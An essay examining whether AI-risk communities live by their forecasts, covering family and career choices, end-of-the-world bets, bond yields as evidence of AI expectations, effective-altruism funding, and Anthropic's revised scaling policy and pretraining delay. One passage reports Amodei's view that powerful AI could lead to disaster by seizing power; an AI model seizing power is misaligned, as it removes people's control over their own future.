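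*Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, February 2025) put its title question to other effective altruists, and only three people replied. One asked what living that way would look like. A university teacher thought the risk was high but would carry on as before, enjoying work and family, and mentioned that their parents owned four houses in a Swedish forest in case of an apocalypse. The third thought that "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years, because even after AI could do most remote jobs, it might take another five to 20 years to displace most workers.

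### Children

Members who expect AGI soon have drawn opposite conclusions about having children. The Indian doctor expected to be dead before the age of 50 but still intended to marry and have children, even though the children might not live to grow up. The doctor reasoned that a short life can be worth living, and that someone who died at five would still have been better off for having lived. Another person in the 2022 thread was reconsidering plans for children and thought they would more likely spend their time and money on children already in their circle. One respondent had started learning about AI safety only because they wanted their children and grandchildren to die of old age.

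A parent's p(doom) is very hard to infer from the size of their family, because people in these communities disagree about ethics at least as much as about AI. Someone who thinks a happy childhood is worth having even if it ends in disaster has little reason to change their plans to have children because of a forecast of AGI by 2035, while someone who thinks it wrong to create a person who will probably die young may be put off by a much lower risk.

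Parents also find it hard to know what to do differently. A father of young daughters wrote that he thought a lot about which careers would still make sense in 20 years. One daughter wanted to be an artist and the other a teacher. He mostly did nothing about it and encouraged them to pursue whatever they liked.

The 2024 LessWrong census nearly provided better evidence. Of the 273 people who answered, 83% had no children, which isn't surprising given their median age of 31. About a third planned to have children or have more, 39% didn't, and 27% were unsure. The census's median prediction for the singularity was 2040, when a baby born in 2025 would be 15.

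Anyone with the individual answers could check whether people who expect the singularity sooner are less likely to want children. They would need to compare people of the same age and relationship status, because a single 22-year-old and a married 38-year-old have other reasons to answer differently. Even then, a link wouldn't show that the forecast came first, because people who don't want children may find it easier to contemplate the end of the world.

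### Careers

Career changes are the biggest sacrifices in these stories, and people usually explain them partly as a way to help others. In 2022 one person was moving from particle physics to AI alignment, for altruistic reasons but also because they didn't want themselves and their friends to die. Another had dropped a plan to earn to give and was studying alignment, despite doubting that they could contribute much. They changed plans because their timelines had shortened and because so much money was then reaching effective altruism that another donor would be less useful. The money from Sam Bankman-Fried stopped when FTX collapsed that November, so someone who had changed plans mainly because of the funding might have wanted to return to earning to give.

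People also adapt their careers to protect themselves. The Indian doctor favoured psychiatry over radiology and surgery, reasoning that patients would want a human psychiatrist for longer, and ruled out any training longer than ten years. A retired software manager, nearly 70, was advising the grandchildren to learn a trade, expecting that robots would be slow to replace plumbers.

Sometimes people make unexpected career changes without changing their beliefs. In 2021 a doctoral student in machine learning in London told the member who later wrote about the minimum pensions that AI would probably kill him, and that nobody in his lab took this seriously. A year later he had left the doctorate and felt much better, but he still thought AI would probably kill him. He had been miserable because he worked among people who dismissed his worry, but an observer who saw only that he had quit might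 conclude that he had stopped worrying about AI.

Only one census question bears on this, a 2024 question about the most important problem in the respondent's field and why they weren't working on it. About 45% said they were working on it, far more than Screwtape had expected. Many of the problems they named concerned AI alignment. But people can also come to think a problem is important because they work on it. Respondents also had to choose a problem within their own field, so a tax lawyer who thought AI was the greatest danger in the world could have named a problem in tax law.

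### Health and other small decisions

One person in the 2022 thread decided against wearing a mouth guard for teeth grinding. The grinding would probably damage their enamel and jaw in the long run, but the guard was uncomfortable, and short timelines tipped the decision. They had also stopped paying much attention to long-term health and no longer worried about dying in a car crash or from Covid, since they now expected to lose fewer years of life if they did. They tried caring less about what they ate too, but junk food made them feel bad straight away.

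This person's choices follow the forecast quite closely. If someone thinks there is an even chance that their teeth won't matter in 30 years, a mouth guard is worth about half as much to them but is just as uncomfortable. That is enough to change a close decision, but not a decision to do something that benefits them today. We should therefore expect even people with very short timelines to look ordinary in most respects, because most of what people do in a day benefits them within a few years.

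Forecasts can also affect health more directly. Over a few months, one effective altruist came to expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner than before. They compared this to a terminal diagnosis, sought counselling and took antidepressants, which helped. They were still saving for retirement, but they spent more freely, held more parties, gave only to work on existential risk and were moving into an AI career. The retirement savings alone would be weak evidence that this person didn't believe the forecast.

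Members of these communities can be quick to act when a danger is near and preparation is cheap. The member who wrote about the minimum pensions had a housemate who began carrying crates of tinned food up to his room in early 2020, because people on rationalist forums had advised stocking up before the new coronavirus spread. The others in the house rolled their eyes, but the pandemic arrived within weeks. If it hadn't, he could still have eaten the food. People who cut their pension contributions because of AI may wait decades to find out whether they were right, and they will be poorer in old age if they were wrong.

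Many of the other changes in the 2022 thread are things people might have wanted to do anyway. One person asked out their crushes, another got back together with a former partner and gave more to charity, and a third planned a long-postponed trip to Thailand. A former "early-retirement fanatic" began spending more, but had also taken time off during the pandemic and discovered that not working didn't suit them. People can't easily tell how much their expectations about AI contributed to such changes. The person who planned the Thailand trip thought shorter timelines had influenced it somewhat, but not very much.

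One candid answer came from someone who had lived as a recluse in their parents' house since their teens. Thinking they might not reach 40 had made them consider leaving home to experience some of life before the world changed beyond recognition, but they said they had not yet done so. Another user later pointed out that time had passed and suggested they consider actually trying. They replied that they had started in a small way and were staying on a friend's organic farm.

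## Bets and interest rates as tests of belief

Critics often challenge people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet money on it. A pessimist who turned out to be right couldn't collect on an ordinary bet, so the sceptic has to pay first. The pessimist can spend that money before the predicted catastrophe, and pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

The economist Caplan (2017) announced the best-known bet of this kind in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. Yudkowsky would owe the money even if AI had taken permanent control but left some people alive, an outcome many members of these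 communities would call doom.

Money that doubles in thirteen years grows by about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) − 1). Caplan saw the deal as mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below that level. He would have offered the same odds against the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

Yudkowsky could also have borrowed $100 from someone else. The table assumes a loan with nothing to repay until 2030.

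| Source of the $100 | Owed if the world survives | Owed if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan's bet | $200 | nothing |
| Loan at 3% above inflation | $147 | nothing |
| Loan at 8% above inflation | $272 | nothing |

The choice between Caplan's bet and an ordinary loan depends on the interest rate a person can get. Someone who can borrow at 3% should prefer the loan even if they are sure the world will end, while someone who can only borrow at 8% should prefer the bet even if they think AI is harmless. Their p(doom) affects only whether they want to bring spending forward at all. If Yudkowsky had no other way to borrow and valued a dollar equally whenever he spent it, he would break even at a 50% chance of doom by 2030. But someone with expensive credit card debt should accept Caplan's offer even at a p(doom) of zero.

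Yudkowsky also had a reason for betting that was unrelated to money. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to keep the world from ending. With only $100 at stake, the joke and the publicity could easily have mattered more than the interest.

A larger stake would make the bet more serious but harder to enforce. If Caplan saw a 10% chance that nobody would repay him, his expected return would fall from 5.5% to 4.6% a year. The two men covered the risk that Yudkowsky dies before repaying by making his heir responsible for the debt if the heir inherits more than $200. But a pessimist who received $100,000 and spent it, as the bet is meant to allow, might not have $200,000 in 2030. The sceptic could ask for a house as security, but someone with a house to offer can usually get a cheaper loan from a bank.

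In Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Greg Colbourn accepts $250 and promises to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. With less than four years to go, that is a real interest rate of more than 18.9% a year. Few people with decent credit would pay so much for a loan, so this is much better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's bet. But $250 is a small sum, and Colbourn may value the attention. In a separate bet for €10,000, the sceptic sent the money to PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development that Colbourn supports. Someone who thinks money might prevent the end of the world has more use for it now than later.

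### Why pessimists don't borrow heavily

Caplan has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the few years they think are left. He thinks doomers obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

Ordinary loans are a poor way to bet on the end of the world, because repayments start at once. Someone who borrows $100,000 over ten years at 8% pays about $1,213 a month. If the world ends after five years, they will already have paid back almost $73,000. If it doesn't, they will owe five more years of payments and may have nothing left from the loan.

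Most members also give survival a substantial chance, so they have to plan for it. In the simple savings model, a 50% chance of catastrophe is a reason to save less but not to run up debts. Money also may not buy what they most want. A researcher who thinks the next five years will decide humanity's future may prefer to spend them working, and borrowing wouldn't give the researcher more time.

Caplan's challenge is fairer to someone who says extinction within a few years is 99% likely, can borrow cheaply and can think of expensive things they would enjoy. That person needs to explain why they aren't borrowing.

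### A bet on growth

People who expect AI to make the world rich can bet normally, because both sides expect to be around to settle. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 agreement in which William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Measuring from the peak means a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

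At odds of four to one, the optimists break even if their chance of winning is 20%. They may need a higher chance to make the bet worthwhile, since they would collect during a boom, when an extra dollar is likely to matter less. If it mattered half as much, they would need a chance of one in three. Moll would send MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to MacAskill depends on how useful donations would be by then.

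This bet is reasonable evidence that MacAskill's credence is above 20% and Moll's is below it. It is almost no evidence of what either believes about extinction, since a catastrophe before the boom would leave nobody to pay. The $5,000 bet in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* covers dramatic changes in either direction by the end of 2044, but it relies on Caplan to judge whether he has lost.

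### Why AI should raise interest rates

Few people make public bets, but millions of investors buy government bonds that won't pay out for decades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an EA Forum post that interest rates on these bonds show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. They developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

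As in the savings model, people have less reason to save if they expect to be either rich or dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth rate. The term *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including because they might not live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer to keep their spending steady over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, implies a rate of 31%.

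Investors who are unsure about AI should push rates up less. Chow and colleagues calculated how much various forecasts would add to the 30-year real rate, assuming that transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings 30% growth.

| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (based on Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 |
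| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Their model gave 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI, so it runs somewhat high, but nothing in the data resembled the last two rows. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years and not highly likely within 30 to 50. Either investors were right, or anyone with a more accurate forecast could make money by betting against government bonds. They leaned towards the first explanation, but recommended treating it as one model among several.

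Raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moved the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates can therefore indicate how soon investors expect transformative AI, but not whether they expect to survive it. A rise in share prices could mean several things, because extinction would make shares worthless but growth might make them more valuable.

### Does the theory hold?

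The evidence for the growth half of the argument is fairly good. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Those people faced a personal risk they had good reason to believe in, and it isn't clear that a bond trader would respond the same way to a forecast of human extinction.

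Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them as they got richer. But if it brought new products, such as a treatment that added thirty healthy years, people might save more now to afford them.

Inequality complicates the prediction further. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up well in advance. Blockworks describes a later paper by Maresca in which workers fear losing their wages and can't invest in risky assets, so they pile into safe ones. In that model, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Chow and colleagues had argued that the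 wealthy would dominate prices even if only they gained from AI, but that assumes the wealthy set the price of safe bonds.

### What happens to bonds when AI improves

Another test of the theory is how bond yields, the returns investors get from holding bonds, change when a new AI model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that long-term US yields fell by about 0.12 percentage points on average around releases in 2023 and 2024. Their July 2026 revision, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates up to December 2025 and finds falls of a similar size that last for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

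One would expect the opposite if good news about AI made investors think that explosive growth or extinction was more likely. In the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1. The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The result held up after a correction for the number of bonds tested when measured over the 15 trading days either side of a release, but not over 30.

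In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Because the two kinds of model use similar technology, it is hard to treat either movement as evidence of what investors believe about AGI. Investors may care more about who will profit, or the releases may have coincided with other news.

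Falling yields could even be a sign of optimism about growth. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. That makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower return. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year could lower yields on ordinary US government bonds by about 0.7 points, provided Congress doesn't use the extra revenue to cut taxes.

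### Why yields have risen since 2022

Although yields dipped around many releases, they have risen overall. The 30-year real yield went from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to around 3% in August 2026, near an 18-year high, according to Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. AI can raise yields without anyone expecting a transformed world, because technology companies are borrowing so much to build data centres. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors are coming round to the communities' view. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Governments were also running large deficits.

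Analysts disagree about how much of the recent rise in long-term yields to attribute to AI. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thought investors might be expecting a better period for productivity. Strategists at ING put AI's share at about a fifth, mostly through expectations of growth, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

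In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle. Their study isn't independent confirmation of the earlier ones, since it builds on Andrews and Farboodi's approach and covers many of the same events. It would also miss expectations that built up gradually between releases.

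Even if the whole 1.4-point rise since 2022 came from expectations of transformative AI, investors would still be far from the communities' forecasts. Chow and colleagues' table would then imply that investors see a little over a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. If the one-fifth share that ING attributes to AI applied to the whole rise, AI would account for about 0.3 points, less than the table gives for a 10% chance. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin still thought investors weren't expecting 30% growth soon, though he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) judges real rates too low even for a lasting productivity boom like that of the 1990s.

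Other investors are making much bolder bets. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) notes that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Those firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their spending shows that some well-informed people expect AI to be extremely valuable. It doesn't show that they expect the economy to grow faster than 4% a year, because a company can make very large profits from AI at that growth rate.

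### What a member's choices add

Bond yields are some evidence about whether the communities' forecasts are right, because they partly reflect what investors expect. They also reflect investors' preferences and the rules they invest under. A member who expects AGI by 2033 should treat low yields much like disagreement from a well-informed stranger, and ask what investors might know. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since AI could become able to do most jobs years before employers use it for them, and growth might stay well below 30% in the meantime.

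Low yields don't show whether members believe their own forecasts. Chow and colleagues suggest that people who really expect AI soon should consider betting against bonds, and mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly that he had done so. The potential profit is large, since a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds that they discuss would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points.

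But this trade pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone without much warning would never collect. Those who expect a slower transition could still run out of money while waiting, or they might agree with Maresca's second paper that safe rates will fall. Most people have also never bet against a bond and may not know how, even if they have a forecast about AI. Even a profitable trade would not be clear evidence of foresight. The rise in real yields from 1.6% to 3% would have cut the price of such a fund by roughly 28%, so a member who bet against it at the end of 2022 could have made money even if deficits caused most of the rise.

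Refusing a simpler bet would be more revealing. Suppose a member says there is a 50% chance of 15% growth in a single year by 2033, and Moll offers them the same four-to-one odds on a $100 stake. By that forecast, the bet is worth $150 on average, or $50 if money would be half as useful after the boom. The member might still decline because they dislike gambling or don't trust Moll to pay. If neither is true and they can easily afford to lose $100, they probably don't believe their forecast.

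## What organisations profess, fund and build

A member who turns down a bet holds both the belief and the money, but in a movement these usually belong to different people. Thousands of members say which causes matter most, a few dozen leaders set strategy, and a handful of very rich donors supply most of the money.

### Stated priorities and actual spending

In the winter of 2023–24, about 600 effective altruists told the EA Survey's organisers how they would divide the movement's resources between causes. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, compare the average answers with two sets of figures from 2019: what the movement spent that year, as estimated by Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and the split that leaders at a forum thought ideal. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of the movement's central organisations, how the movement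 should divide its money over the next five years.

| Cause | Spending, 2019 | Leaders' ideal, 2019 | Members' ideal, 2023–24 | Leaders' ideal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | about 44% | 11% | 30% | 16% |
| AI risk | about 10% | similar to 2024 | 23% | 27% |
| Farm animals | about 13% | 9.5% | 19% | 15% |

Only the two columns for 2019 describe the same year. That year, global health got about four times the share that leaders thought ideal, and AI got well under half of its ideal share. Members in 2023–24 also wanted less for global health and more for AI than each received in 2019. But spending may have moved closer to their wishes or past them by then, given events such as the rise and collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

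Members also disagreed with leaders. In their 2024 answers, leaders on average gave 45% of resources to longtermist causes and 23% to causes that help people alive today. Members who answered a similar question that year gave 35% and 37%. Leaders also differed widely among themselves, with individual figures for AI alone ranging from about 5% to 45%.

Few of these people control much of the money. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) identifies the main funder as Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major funder and gives partly through his Survival and Flourishing Fund. If Moskovitz and Tuna want to support global health as well as AI safety, funding totals will reflect that, whatever the movement's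 leaders prefer.

Even a donor who agreed with the leaders might have divided its money in much the same way. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks AI safety is the most important cause. It finds AI projects needing $15 million that it expects to do more good per dollar than bed nets, but it expects the next project on its list to do less. It should spend $15 million on AI and $85 million on bed nets. An outsider who treated the grants as a list of priorities would conclude that the foundation cared more than five times as much about malaria.

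Causes also differ in how much extra money they can use well, which funders call "room for more funding". A malaria charity can often spend a large grant on more nets. A research group of ten can't grow to a hundred within a year without hiring people it would otherwise turn down.

Such limits vary with the kind of work. Rethink Priorities asked organisations at the 2024 forum how much more money they could use over the next year before an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it does now. The answers from what works out as 11 organisations, which mostly support the movement itself, totalled $86 million. Organisations have a reason to name a high figure, but if they were roughly right, a shortage of projects didn't explain why donors weren't giving them more.

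On average, the leaders thought the movement should spend about 12% of its money each year for the next five years, with answers ranging from 5% to 25%. If it kept spending 12% a year and the rest earned 5% a year, almost half of the original sum would remain in 2033, the median forecast for AGI among the leaders at the 2026 Summit.

The seemingly slow rate may be compatible with such short timelines, because the two groups of leaders were different, much of the money is for global health, and a median of 2033 leaves an even chance that AGI comes later. Some of the 25 also said they might answer differently if given more than half an hour. A better test would be whether they recommend a higher rate when their timelines get shorter.

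### Gleiberman's two versions of effective altruism

Gleiberman's main argument is about a different mismatch, between what the movement tells the public and what its core members want. On this account, the movement publicly promotes giving to proven charities that help the world's poor, but its core members have focused on AI, existential risk and the far future from the beginning. Newcomers join for the charitable giving, and some of them gradually adopt the core members' priorities.

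The two versions share a vocabulary, which Gleiberman thinks makes the move easier. In introductory books and talks, "impartiality" means caring about people however far away they live, while among core members it mostly means caring about people however far in the future they live. Likewise, "the world's most pressing problems" can mean malaria to one audience and misaligned AI to another without anyone saying anything false.

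Gleiberman spent four years reading what the movement's members put online, without interviewing them or joining in. The study draws on 4,836 documents, including 1,197 from three forums. The documents include a 2018 plan in which the Centre for Effective Altruism describes outreach as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

Some of the quotations are damaging. In a 2011 forum discussion, a student said that the careers service that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to measure good in lives saved. An anonymous leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right, and that the service should "talk about lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw the rest of effective altruism as "important only insofar as" it raised visibility and eventually brought people to existential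 risk. In 2015 Scott Alexander agreed that supporters of AI risk work should keep fairly quiet about it in public.

Defenders can reply that people who want to do the most good, and agree on what "good" means, can naturally choose different causes. Someone may choose AI over malaria, for example, because they think people today can affect the far future. The movement was also open about its interest in AI. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers often started with poverty or animals and then found the arguments about existential risk convincing, and a popular 2015 book by the philosopher Peter Singer discussed AI in its last chapter.

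Members objected to the practice too. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan complained that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples, and urged everyone to name the cause they really thought best. By 2019 a guide for local groups advised organisers to mention AI early so that newcomers wouldn't feel tricked, though it still suggested that poverty and animals were easier places to start. In 2024 the leaders whom Rethink Priorities surveyed tended to favour separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism at top universities, which would let students who care about AI go straight to an AI safety group.

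Newcomers may also have joined for the general idea more than for a particular cause. Elsey and Moss found that 57% of respondents thought they would probably have got involved even if the movement had done little about the causes they cared about at the time, and 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. The survey missed anyone who had felt deceived and left.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) takes a middle position, suggesting that effective altruism is partly "esoteric". Philosophers use this term for a moral view that may, by its own standards, recommend that people not spread or follow it openly. To do the most good, people need to think somewhat indirectly, using that aim to choose more immediate ones. Promoting a simple public message about giving could be one of these. But people who hear only that message can't decide whether they agree with the reasons behind it.

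The quotations are good evidence that some influential people deliberately led with poverty while caring more about AI, but much weaker evidence that the work on poverty was a front. Gleiberman doesn't count how many of the documents fit each version, and treats the leaders' aims as the movement's real ones, so members who sincerely put poverty first hardly count against the argument. A front would also be unlikely to receive 44% of the money. Gleiberman accepts that everyone involved believes they are doing good.

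Donations can also mislead in the other direction. Gleiberman quotes a member of the movement who guessed in 2019 that most longtermists gave to charities chosen for their short-term benefits, and who thought such "symbolic" gifts might be justified. Gleiberman sees these gifts as a way to protect the movement's reputation. But some of the donors may have doubted longtermism more than they admitted, in which case their gifts reflected their operative beliefs better than their arguments did.

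### Why a worried company would build AI

Some of the same donors also backed the AI company Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI because he feared it wasn't taking the dangers of AI seriously enough. In a January 2026 essay described in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away. He thought it plausible, though not inevitable, that such AI would lead to disaster, for example by seizing power.

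Anthropic nevertheless builds some of the most advanced AI. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather see developers who care about safety working at the frontier than leave it to others.

Whether this follows depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% if a careless company builds the first superhuman AI and 15% if a careful one does, and that a careful company joining the race has a 30% chance of building it first. If its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 25% to 22%. But another competitor also pressures everyone to hurry. If that adds more than three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the careful company has made things worse, even though it is safer than its rivals.

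Someone with a very high p(doom) could therefore sincerely join such a company or campaign to shut it down. The case for joining is stronger if rivals copy the company's precautions, and weaker if the company draws money and talent away from something harmless or loosens its precautions to keep up.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known precaution was a promise to pause training if its AI outgrew its safety procedures, regardless of what other companies did. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous ability, such as helping people to make biological weapons, and the safeguards that each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, by which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

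On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

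In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the original plan had relied on hopes that didn't work out. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, which would help it persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available, and governments moved slowly. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels, since researchers at RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect an AI model from the most capable state hackers.

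The post also claims some successes. Anthropic built better filters to meet its own requirements, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. This is some evidence that rivals copy a careful company, though OpenAI and DeepMind might have written such policies anyway. If rivals do copy a careful company, they would presumably also copy one that becomes less careful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

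Competition can't fully explain the change, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. An unconditional promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped this one when it began to expect difficulty keeping it. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer paused while careless ones raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". It did announce the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word. But anyone who joined or funded the company because of the promise now knows that it was closer to a plan, which the company could revise.

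Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in the situation Anthropic expects, where several companies are close together in AI development and at least one is careless. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification adds no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

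### The statement and the delay

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", the statement accuses the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. Their newsletter, "AISN #86", reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

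The signers included AI safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, and Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI is so dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can still find Anthropic inconsistent, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about how risky the company's work is, and the charge of inconsistency has to be judged on its merits. The accusation of hypocrisy is incomplete, because racing to build something first follows from the calculated bet if the alternative is a more careless winner. The signers would need to show that Anthropic makes the race worse by taking part, or that it isn't much more careful than its rivals.

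Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was mainly to improve alignment and security against theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

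The AI Futures Project gave a different estimate of the delay in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026). In its model, the pause in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a sixteenth of the six weeks. The delay is small partly because Anthropic's competitors don't stop and its own smaller-scale research continues.

Both descriptions can be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up by delaying and the forecasters were estimating the delay's effect on the world. Anthropic's loss is the better guide to its sincerity, since a company that gives up six weeks in a close race, with no rule forcing it to, probably cares about something besides winning. It may also care about its reputation, especially just after such a public attack and before selling shares. The forecasters' estimate of two or three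 days, which is very little, is the better guide to whether the delay makes anyone safer.

The small estimate also somewhat supports Anthropic's argument in February that one company can't achieve much by pausing alone. Amodei has asked for collective action instead. In July 2026 he and over 1,100 other employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes the objection that the industry could in theory stop the work itself. It could, but no single signer's company could make the others stop. A company can consistently want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

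### What would count against Anthropic's case

A company can excuse almost anything by saying that it has to stay at the frontier, but that excuse would not cover everything Anthropic might do. Anthropic's reason for not pausing is that its rivals would carry on, so it could not use that reason to oppose well-designed rules that bound every developer equally. Nor would the excuse cover neglecting precautions that would hardly set it back in the race. Anthropic's bet requires it to be near the frontier but not to push the frontier forward, so repeatedly releasing models well ahead of everyone else's would need a separate defence.

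Loosening safeguards just as they begin to matter would also count against Anthropic, and there is already some evidence that it has done so. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it reported that its newest model hadn't reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to establish with confidence. It dropped the unilateral pledge two weeks later.

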